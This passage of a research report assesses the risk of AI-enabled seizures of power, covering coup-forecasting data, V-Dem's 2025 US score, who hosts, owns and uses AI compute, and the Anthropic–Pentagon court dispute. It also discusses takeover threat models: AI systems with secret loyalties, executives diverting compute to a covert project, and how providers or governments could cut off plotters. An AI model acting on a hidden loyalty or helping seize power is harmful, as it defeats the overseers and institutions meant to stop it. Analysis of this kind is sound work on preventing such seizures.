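One finding was that stronger judicial constraints on the executive were associated with a higher risk of a coup. The students suggest that rulers in some countries use the courts as weapons, so a high score does not reflect a real check. If the association is genuine, an index that treats strong courts as protection against every kind of seizure would be wrong about coups, even if it were right about presidents who dismantle the constitution.

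The students also compare each country's current risk with its historical average, using a z-score, which measures the difference in standard deviations. They call Haiti's predicted probability in 2024, about 0.3, relatively low, but its z-score was 1.57, and they report a coup weeks later. In Ward and Beger's model, the country at greatest risk had a probability of only 0.12. If 0.3 is low in the students' model, its outputs can't be ordinary annual probabilities, so the two models' numbers aren't directly comparable.

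The country is therefore a good unit for assessing the risk of ordinary coups. The army's role in politics, the type of regime and the recent history of coups are national traits, and they help identify the countries where another attempt is more likely.

### Countries with almost no events

Only 12 of the 457 attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded were in Europe, and four of those succeeded. None was in the United States, but 61 years without an attempt is weak evidence that the risk there is low. If the American risk were 2% a year, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing no attempt in 61 years (0.98⁶¹ ≈ 0.29).

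Ward and Beger's American estimate therefore had to come almost entirely from data on other countries. It assumes that the conditions that accompanied coups in Burundi or Thailand would also accompany one in Washington. Advanced AI would make this assumption harder to defend. The army's political influence is such a strong predictor at least partly because plotters have needed soldiers, and in Forethought's scenarios they no longer do.

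The London School of Economics summary reports that the students' models also entirely missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students regard this as a limit on the method's scope, since it uses structural conditions and can't detect a crisis that grows out of political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms. That is fair, but an incumbent in an established democracy would probably try to seize power in those circumstances.

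It is also unclear whether the assault belongs in a list of coups. The Cline Center classifies an event whose identifier appears to stand for the United States on 6 January 2021 as both a dissident coup and an "auto-coup", its term for a self-coup. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups. One such decision changes little for a country with dozens of attempts, but it determines whether the United States has any event in the data.

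### Foreign sponsors and waves of coups

The usual statistical methods treat countries as independent cases, or need some correction if they are not. Coups often involve foreign actors. Powell and Thyne think the 1953 coup in Iran was unlikely to have happened without the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), but they count it because Iranians overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq. Their dataset lists the coup under Iran and shows nothing for the United States that year. When the Tanzanian army removed Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, the main actors were foreign, so the dataset leaves the event out.

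This treatment works for studying where governments fall. Studying who brings them down would also require recording the sponsor, which could be done by making each row a pair of countries, a possible sponsor and a possible target. With 161 countries, there would be 25,760 such pairs each year, nearly all without an event. Pairing 20 AI companies with the 161 countries would give a more manageable 3,220 pairs, but nobody has decades of past events to fill them with.

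Coups may also spread by example. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successful military takeovers in nine African countries since 2020, including two each in Mali and Burkina Faso. Officers may have learned from neighbouring countries that they could get away with a coup. But the countries may have had similar problems at the same time, and several had a history of coups. The cluster alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

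If officers did copy each other, the 11 takeovers provide less evidence about national causes than 11 unrelated coups would. A model that treats them as unrelated will understate the uncertainty in its estimates. Researchers can partly correct for this, while keeping the country as the unit, by adding a column for recent coups in neighbouring countries. For AI, though, the relevant countries might be those whose armies buy from the same supplier, wherever they are.

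### Companies in Bengal and Chile

Some private companies have helped overthrow a government or tried to keep one from taking office. The English East India Company, a trading company with its own army, went furthest. In June 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured its settlement at Calcutta. The company retook the town early in 1757 and secretly agreed with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, to put him on the throne. At Plassey on 23 June, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the company's troops against the nawab's much larger army, much of which stood aside because its commanders were in the plot.

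Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the company and its officers large sums. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which gave it many of the powers of a state. Historians agree on this sequence but dispute who started the conspiracy. Some argue that the company's agents organised it, and others that courtiers and bankers in Bengal had already turned against the previous nawab and drew the company in.

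Under Powell and Thyne's rules, Plassey would be a coup if Mir Jafar was the main actor and an external attack if the company was. Neither label would show that a company ended up with the revenues of a country. Plassey resembles Forethought's example of an executive with a private army more than any case in the modern coup data does, although the company needed allies inside the nawab's army to win.

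The case of International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) is more ambiguous. This American company owned most of Chile's telephone company and feared that Salvador Allende, a socialist, would nationalise it. A US Senate committee investigating covert action in Chile found that ITT gave about $350,000 to the campaign of Allende's conservative opponent in 1970, and that the CIA advised the company on how to pass on the money. After Allende came first in the vote, ITT's chief executive offered the US government up to $1 million to help keep him from taking office. Nobody took up the offer, and Allende became president that November.

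Chile's armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. The US Senate's Church Committee, which reported in 1975, found no evidence of direct American involvement in the coup. It did document years of American pressure on his government, and ITT had encouraged that pressure. People still disagree about how much it contributed to his fall. ITT clearly interfered in 1970, but its responsibility for the coup is much harder to establish.

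These two cases can't show how often companies interfere in this way, because both are famous for what followed. Estimating a rate would require a list of all companies with the means to interfere in a government, including those that never tried. The cases also give some support to country data, since the East India Company relied on Mir Jafar, and in Chile the national armed forces acted.

### The American score in 2025

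Country measures can register important changes even in a state that leads in AI. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, publishes a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. The index combines measures of election quality, political freedoms, checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. More than 4,200 scholars and other country experts contribute to the underlying data.

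*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts the American score at 0.79 in 2023, about 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The 24% fall in the last year took the United States from 20th to 51st of 179 countries and was the largest single-year decline in an American series that goes back to 1789. By the same measure, Viktor Orbán took more than four years to bring about a similar decline in Hungary.

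Most of the change was in the checks on the president. The index of legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, which Nord and colleagues describe as a loss of one-third, though the drop is closer to 29%. The rating for oversight of the executive, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

These are the institutions that would have to stop a president who wanted an army of AI systems loyal to him, so the 2025 decline is relevant to Forethought's threat models even though the score does not cover AI. The decline also shows why the choice of national indicators matters. Ward and Beger's forecast ranked the United States 103rd largely because of infant mortality, whereas V-Dem's experts responded to events in Congress.

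The score has limits as a warning. V-Dem reassesses its election indicators only in election years, so the 2025 figure still relies on the 2024 elections, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. The score could fall further after the November 2026 midterm elections. China, the other leading country in AI, is already among the lowest-scoring countries and has little room to fall, so a new concentration of power there might barely change its score.

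The experts' ratings could have fallen by more than the institutions changed if the experts had become gloomier about American politics in general. Nord and colleagues also cite facts that don't depend on such ratings. In 2025, President Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. These figures support the direction of the change but can't confirm that it was 24%. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, so comparisons between years should use a single edition.

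Global averages also depend on how countries are weighted. Nord and colleagues find that global democracy is back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, back to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, and at its lowest in over 50 years if they are weighted by economic output. An average weighted by compute would depend mostly on a few countries, and the American decline would affect it even more.

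The economist Kaushik Basu objects to measuring global democracy by any sum of country scores, though he considers V-Dem's work among the most rigorous possible. In *The problem of assessing democratic decline*, he imagines a world in which every country is a democracy and one major power begins to violate the rights of people in other countries while keeping its own institutions intact. Democracy in the world would have declined, but no country's score would change. He argues that a measure of global democracy must include what powerful states do beyond their borders, and accepts that it would be complicated to design.

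## Measurements of who hosts, owns and uses AI compute, and how fast capability spreads

Basu objected that country scores leave out what powerful states do beyond their borders. With AI, states exert much of that influence through companies that own chips, operate data centres or sell access to models, and researchers have begun to measure it. Some count machines by location, and others by who operates, owns or uses them. Countries and companies rank differently in almost every count.

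### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), made the first map of the AI chips that anyone can rent. They listed every cloud region that three US companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese companies (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) offered to customers in October 2023, and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. The H100, launched in 2023, was the best of these for training models. The older chips were the A100 (2020) and the V100 (2017).

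The six companies had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues called countries "Compute North" if their chips were good enough to train models, and "Compute South" if their chips were better suited to running finished models. They called all other countries the "Compute Desert", and most of these had no cloud region at all.

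China had 27 regions with the chips, more than any other country. The United States had 22, and all other countries together had 52. But eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. China had none, because American export controls covered the H100 from its launch. Two-thirds of China's 27 regions offered nothing newer than the V100.

Counting cloud regions treats a region with a few hundred chips and a region with a hundred thousand alike. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, partly to learn how many chips regions contain, but none could or would give numbers. The experts generally agreed that an American region probably had more chips of any given type than a region elsewhere, so the American lead is probably larger than the count suggests.

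The census covers only public cloud regions, so it also leaves out private clusters. For example, at the end of 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in two data centres in Memphis, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute exists and who has it.

The same researchers later added three European providers, bringing the total to nine companies with about 70% of the global market. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) assesses who has compute at three levels: how much is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips. A data centre in Frankfurt that Microsoft runs on Nvidia chips is German by territory but American by provider and by chip vendor.

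ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions, spread across 33 countries, had AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI). Of those countries, 24 had chips suited to training and nine could only run finished models. The United States had 26 equipped regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, although the earlier census had also counted equipped regions in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Either the providers had withdrawn old chips or the researchers had changed what they counted. Since three countries left the list in under two years, the lower places in such a table may not mean much.

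American companies run 87 of these regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Counting by provider instead of territory raises the American share from 20% to 66% and the Chinese share from 17% to 30%, and lowers the European share from 20% to 5%. Fifty-seven of the regions are in countries that have no provider of their own in the data, partly because the researchers only included companies from the United States, China and Europe. Local providers elsewhere may add some capacity. Concentration is greater still by chip vendor, since Nvidia supplied most of the chips.

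Hawkins and colleagues reserve the highest degree of "compute sovereignty" for countries that have data centres on their soil and domestic companies to run them. Only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify.

Both the location of AI compute and its provider matter when assessing the risk of a power seizure, because the host government and the provider can intervene in different ways. The host government can send police to the data center or cut its electricity, while the provider can remotely close one customer's account without interrupting the others. If a group of officers were planning a coup with a rented model, their own government would be the least likely party to find out, and the provider might be the only one able to.

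Official statistics will nevertheless soon measure AI compute by the territory that hosts it. The OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* uses the census method to sort economies by the cloud compute they host, and the results will contribute to an OECD index of AI. *The geography of AI compute*, an OECD web article, acknowledges that the method shows which types of chip are available in a place but not how many.

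### American operators abroad

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, looked at who runs data centres outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool and by hand, and found 775 existing or planned ones in 123 countries, with reported investment of about $360 billion. Few companies publish how many chips a site has, so Richardson and colleagues used each project's investment value as a rough guide to its computing power.

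American companies operate 18% of the projects, which account for 48% of the total value. Among projects that sources described as serving AI, they operate 27% by number and 56% by value. Across all projects, Chinese companies operate 5% by value, and companies from other countries operate 11% in their home countries. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for the remaining 36% of the value.

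American and Chinese operators are rarely in the same country. In 26 countries, American companies account for all the value whose operator is known. Chinese companies do so in eight, mostly in Africa and South Asia. Only five countries, including Kenya and Saudi Arabia, have both.

The operator's nationality matters because international law gives a government authority over its own companies abroad (the nationality principle) as well as over what happens on its soil (the territorial principle). The US government can therefore claim jurisdiction over an American operator in Kenya. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to give the government data on request, wherever the data is stored.

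Richardson and colleagues combined the two principles to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. They took from Synergy Research Group, a market research company, an estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States. They then assumed that American companies operate the same share of the other 46% as they do of the value in the dataset:

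0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

Of the 76% total, 54 percentage points come from US territory and 22 from American operators abroad. Using the 56% figure for AI projects instead of the 48% figure raises the total to 80%.

The two parts of the sum measure somewhat different things. Synergy's figure appears in an item about hyperscale data centres, so it probably covers only the largest companies' fleets, and it is not specific to AI. The dataset includes government supercomputers and projects not yet built. The researchers also asked their search tool for "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies, which may have favoured some kinds of project over others.

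The unidentified operators could raise the estimate considerably. If all of them were American, the American share abroad would be 84% and the total 93%. If they resembled the identified ones, of which American companies have 75% by value, the total would be about 89%. Missing Chinese projects would lower the estimate, and Richardson and colleagues warn that their coverage of China is thin. If the projects they missed were worth as much as all those they found, and American companies operated none of them, the American share abroad would be 24% and the total 65%. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to about 90%, although it cannot be below 54% unless Synergy's estimate is wrong.

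The data also end in the third quarter of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute at the end of that year was new. The dataset will include some of it as planned projects but will miss much of it.

A legal claim also does not guarantee control. A law that compels a company to hand over data does not by itself let a government decide what a data centre computes. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on enforcement powers, whether the company cooperates, and international agreements, and that several governments can make claims on the same data centre at once.

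Cloud companies now sell products that are supposed to weaken such claims. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) find in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that these products often change the form of a country's dependence on American companies without ending it. One Microsoft service lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud so that the company can't read their data, but Microsoft could still suspend the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still applies.

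Countries can also get compute through what Nvidia calls AI factories, complete data centres that local telecommunications companies often operate. Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries in which Nvidia had led or supported such projects. A country that buys one may no longer need an American operator but still needs an American chip supplier. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information.

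The table below collects the country counts. Its first row comes from an OECD count of scientific supercomputers, cited by Lehdonvirta and colleagues. Most of those supercomputers were not designed for AI.

| What is counted | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers in the TOP500 list, by location | 25% | 32% | 21% in the EU |
| Cloud regions with Nvidia AI chips, by location, October 2023 | 22 | 27 | 52 |
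| Cloud regions with H100s, by location, October 2023 | 8 | 0 | 1, in the Netherlands |
| Cloud regions with AI accelerators, by location, later census | 26 | 22 | 84, of which 27 in the EU |
| The same regions, by nationality of provider | 87 | 39 | 6, all European |
| Value of projects outside the United States, by nationality of operator | 48% | 5% | 11% local companies, 36% unknown |

China leads in two of the six rows, both of which measure the presence of machines but not their quality. The United States leads in the other four, by a wide margin where operators are counted. If an assessor combined all six rows into a composite index, China's position would depend mainly on the weights.

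### Owners, tenants and users

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, all American, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. To make these estimates, Epoch AI starts with chip suppliers' reported revenue and divides it among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports.

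The 71% figure is a rough check on the 76% estimate because it comes from different data. xAI's Memphis sites would add almost three percentage points to the hyperscalers' share, and other American cloud companies would add more, so American companies own about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, wherever it is located. Richardson and colleagues estimated a different quantity, which includes foreign-owned chips on American soil, but the ownership share makes a figure near 76% easier to believe.

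Epoch AI attributes rented compute to the company that rents it out, leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, and does not record where the chips are. A chip's rated speed may also be a poor measure of how useful it is for a particular task.

Owning compute is different from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. Google and Meta own enormous amounts of compute, but they use much of it to serve cloud customers or to select the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used at the end of 2025. Each estimate comes with an interval that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true figure.

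| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent company |
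| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent company |

OpenAI ranks first in compute used but close to last in compute owned. Its lead over Google DeepMind is uncertain because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its compute. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, but Epoch AI considers Anthropic almost certainly well behind. The ranges can overlap despite a near-certain gap if the two estimates share assumptions, such as how much computing power a given amount of electricity supports, because an error in a shared assumption would move both estimates in the same direction. Some of the evidence for the gap comes from an internal memo by OpenAI, an interested party, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9.

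The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Suppliers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them; if it takes six months, about 12 million were running and they used 51%. Epoch AI judged in May that they probably used less than half.

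Their share may grow. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Such growth would be extremely expensive, and Epoch AI doubts that the trend can continue without dramatic changes to the economy.

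The company using a data centre can also change while the owner and host country stay the same. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis data centres, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If nothing else had changed since the end of 2025, this contract would have cut SpaceXAI's compute use roughly in half and raised Anthropic's by a quarter.

Who owns the hardware affects how many outsiders could interrupt an executive who misused a company's models. An Anthropic executive would be using machines owned by Amazon or Google, which could cut off the service, although they might not know what the models were doing. A Google executive would be using Google's own machines, so no outside owner could cut them off. Customers could also provide warning. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users. Its leaders could roughly double the compute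 available for a secret project by diverting that half, but about a billion people would notice the disruption to the service.

The table of users includes no Chinese companies. Epoch AI (2026) attributes this largely to the progress of its research, since it knows the American industry better. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to a report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho listed on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. This gives a rough idea of the difference in commercial scale, but revenue is a poor guide to capability, particularly for companies that give their models away.

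In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. He divides the compute of multinational models among the countries involved, and cautions that his chart describes the models in the database, not all AI investment or capability.

An assessor could consult all four datasets and find no link between ByteDance and the cluster it planned to use in Malaysia, even though newspapers had already reported one. The Oxford census would omit the cluster because Aolani Cloud is not one of the nine providers it covers. The data on projects outside the United States end too early to include it. Epoch AI's ownership figures would attribute the cluster's 36,000 chips to a cloud company, and its figures on use do not yet cover any Chinese developer.

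### How long a lead lasts

Compute may be concentrated while the models trained on it spread widely. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

If these estimates are right, a developer can control who uses a given capability for only months. Colonels who lost their account with a developer could switch to an open-weight model of similar ability a few months later. If they had to rent the hardware to run it, a cloud company could still refuse them, and the five hyperscalers own most of that hardware. The spread of models therefore weakens developers' control more than cloud companies' control.

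Frontier models give some advantage even if the lag before open-weight models catch up is short. An attacker with an open-weight model would lack the superiority that Forethought's hacking path requires, at least over an army using the frontier model. But a government without access to frontier models would have to defend itself with the same open-weight models as the plotters.

A group can also have a model without having enough compute to run it on a large scale. A few conspirators who want an adviser need only modest hardware, but a group that wanted AI systems to replace thousands of officials or research new weapons would need to run a great many copies at once. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would give it a large advantage over most governments even if everyone had the same model.

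Fully automating AI research could also make a four-month lead much more significant. If it sped up progress as much as Davidson thinks possible, a developer that stayed four months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equivalent to three years of progress at recent rates. Open-weight developers might automate their research too, but they would start later and with less compute.

Access to the strongest cyber capabilities has meanwhile narrowed to selected users, as with Claude Mythos. This makes access less equal and the lag between open-weight models and the best models harder to measure. If researchers compare open-weight models with the best publicly available model, they will understate how far open-weight models are behind the best existing model, and every restricted release will make the error larger. Models that developers have finished but not announced have the same effect.

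Anyone with suitable hardware can have AI below a certain level of capability, so an indicator of national "access to AI" at that level would mostly measure hardware and skills. Access to more capable AI depends on whether a company or government chooses to include a particular customer. Counts of cloud regions don't reflect those choices, and a country's position could change overnight if it were added to or removed from a list.

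### Firms or the governments above them

One objection to country scores is that they assess the wrong unit. A score for Brazil that includes the country's cloud regions counts machines that foreign companies largely control. A score for the United States does not distinguish Google, which owns its chips, from OpenAI, which rents them. Contracts such as the one for Colossus 1 move large amounts of capability between companies without changing any national total. Weymouth, in *Digital Disintegration*, argues that the international order was designed to discipline states rather than firms and is poorly equipped to manage the power of companies that control digital infrastructure. On this view, an assessor should start with about ten companies and ask what each could do and who could stop it.

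The same figures also support the opposite conclusion. Nearly all of those companies are American and most of the rest are Chinese, so the concentration of compute in firms may chiefly increase the power of two governments. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a theory of how this happens. They observe that global networks tend to develop hubs, because each new user prefers to join where the others already are, until most of the traffic passes through a few firms. A government with authority over those firms can then use the network against others in two ways.

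Farrell and Newman use "panopticon effect" for the ability to watch what passes through a hub, and "chokepoint effect" for the ability to shut others out of it. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries messages between the world's banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from SWIFT's American data centre. In 2012, under European sanctions and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very difficult for Iran to be paid for its exports. To use either effect, a government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can exercise that authority.

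AI has hubs of this kind. The United States provides an estimated 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, according to the World Bank. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks infrastructure projects meant to make countries less dependent on others, and finds that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of these projects. A cloud operator that records who trains which models would give its government something like a panopticon. Chokepoints already exist for chips. The Decoder reports, for instance, that the United Arab Emirates has excluded Chinese technology in exchange for American products. Chokepoints may also exist for models. *The Sovereignty Paradox*, a paper by the consultancy Axon Partners Group, describes an American export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide.

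Some of the chokepoints are outside both countries. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Chatham House calls this a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Dutch. Taiwan is in a similar position because of TSMC. The 2023 census found two regions with AI chips in the Netherlands and one in Taiwan, so a ranking by hosted compute would place both far below their actual importance.

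Using a chokepoint also encourages others to work around it. American export controls kept the best Nvidia chips out of China, and Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute there, measured by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains that the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty with different standards of European ownership. Few countries can go as far as China, and Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* holds that only a "duopoly" can currently afford independence at every stage, from chips to models.

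Which of the two readings is more useful depends on who is trying to seize power. If the plotters are colonels in a country that rents its AI from American companies, the two readings lead to much the same conclusion. A company can close the account, and the US government can order it to, so it matters little which of them an assessor examines first, as long as one of them is willing to act.

The reading that favours governments is incomplete if the plotter heads an American developer. The US government has authority over the company, but Farrell and Newman's theory assumes that the government can also direct the hub. A secret loyalty would make that assumption false without officials knowing. The assessor would therefore need information about the company that its government might not have.

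The case for using firms as the unit of assessment is weaker when the threat is a US president who wants to dismantle the checks on his own power. He would control every legal power that Washington can use to stop a coup abroad, including authority over perhaps three-quarters of the world's compute. A company could refuse an order and contest it in court, but its success would depend on American judges and legislators, whose checks on the president weakened in 2025 by V-Dem's measures. A country score therefore still measures something essential about this risk for people in every country whose AI runs on American machines.

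## Case studies of governments and firms disputing control of AI

In 2026 Anthropic took a dispute with the Pentagon to two federal courts, and any company that defied an American president would similarly depend on American judges. The dispute is probably the best-documented so far between a government and a frontier developer over what an AI system may do, because the lawsuits made emails, contract terms and technical testimony public. The other cases concern data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and two decisions about Microsoft's customers. Nobody in these cases tried to seize power, but governments and companies used some of the means of control that Forethought assumes in its scenarios.

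### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

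Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

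Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it changed suppliers. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes on the security of government technology, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713.

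Anthropic had less control over Claude Gov than this dispute suggests. It had shaped the model through training, but after delivering a copy, it could not access that copy, alter it or shut it down, and it could not read the Pentagon's prompts. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. The two limits were therefore only contractual promises, and Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken them. Anthropic also could not change the model gradually. It would have had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would have tested before using.

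The Pentagon directed the system and could remove it at any time, while Anthropic could decide how to train the next version and whether to supply one. The Pentagon's assessment had missed this division of control. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, warned in the memo behind the designation that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim. An assessor who assumed that developers can always switch off their models would make the same mistake. Anthropic did switch off two models worldwide after an American export-control order, but a developer can't do that to a copy that someone else runs.

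### Two courts and two statutes

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Much of her reasoning concerns how officials behaved. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract, and several agencies kept discussing how to use Claude Mythos. Lin struck down the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

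The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other statute, Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as such a risk because Anthropic admits that it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He held that the company's motives made no difference under this statute, although the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as having no reason to doubt its "noble intentions".

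The majority relied partly on Claude's refusals of requests from government users and on a disagreement over whether the contract allowed an overseas military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin's order makes both pieces of evidence look weaker. The refusals she discusses happened at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem. The disagreement over the operation began with an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

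*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that it was enough for the majority that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority did not need to find that Anthropic had interfered with anything. The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin attributed its action to retaliation for public criticism, and Katsas to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports his reasoning that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and kept trying to do business with the company.

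Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "otherwise manipulate" covered only subversive or deceptive conduct, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and words in a list usually take some of their meaning from their neighbours. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review adds that a software company could now count as a risk simply because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

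Both rulings are in force because they concern different statutes. Lin's injunction still blocks the designation under section 3252, but the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The Associated Press notes that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the federal government as a whole.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive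 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the full court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop weapons, but RedState's summary of the appeals court's opinion lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted. Public statements therefore leave even the scope of the disputed limits unclear.

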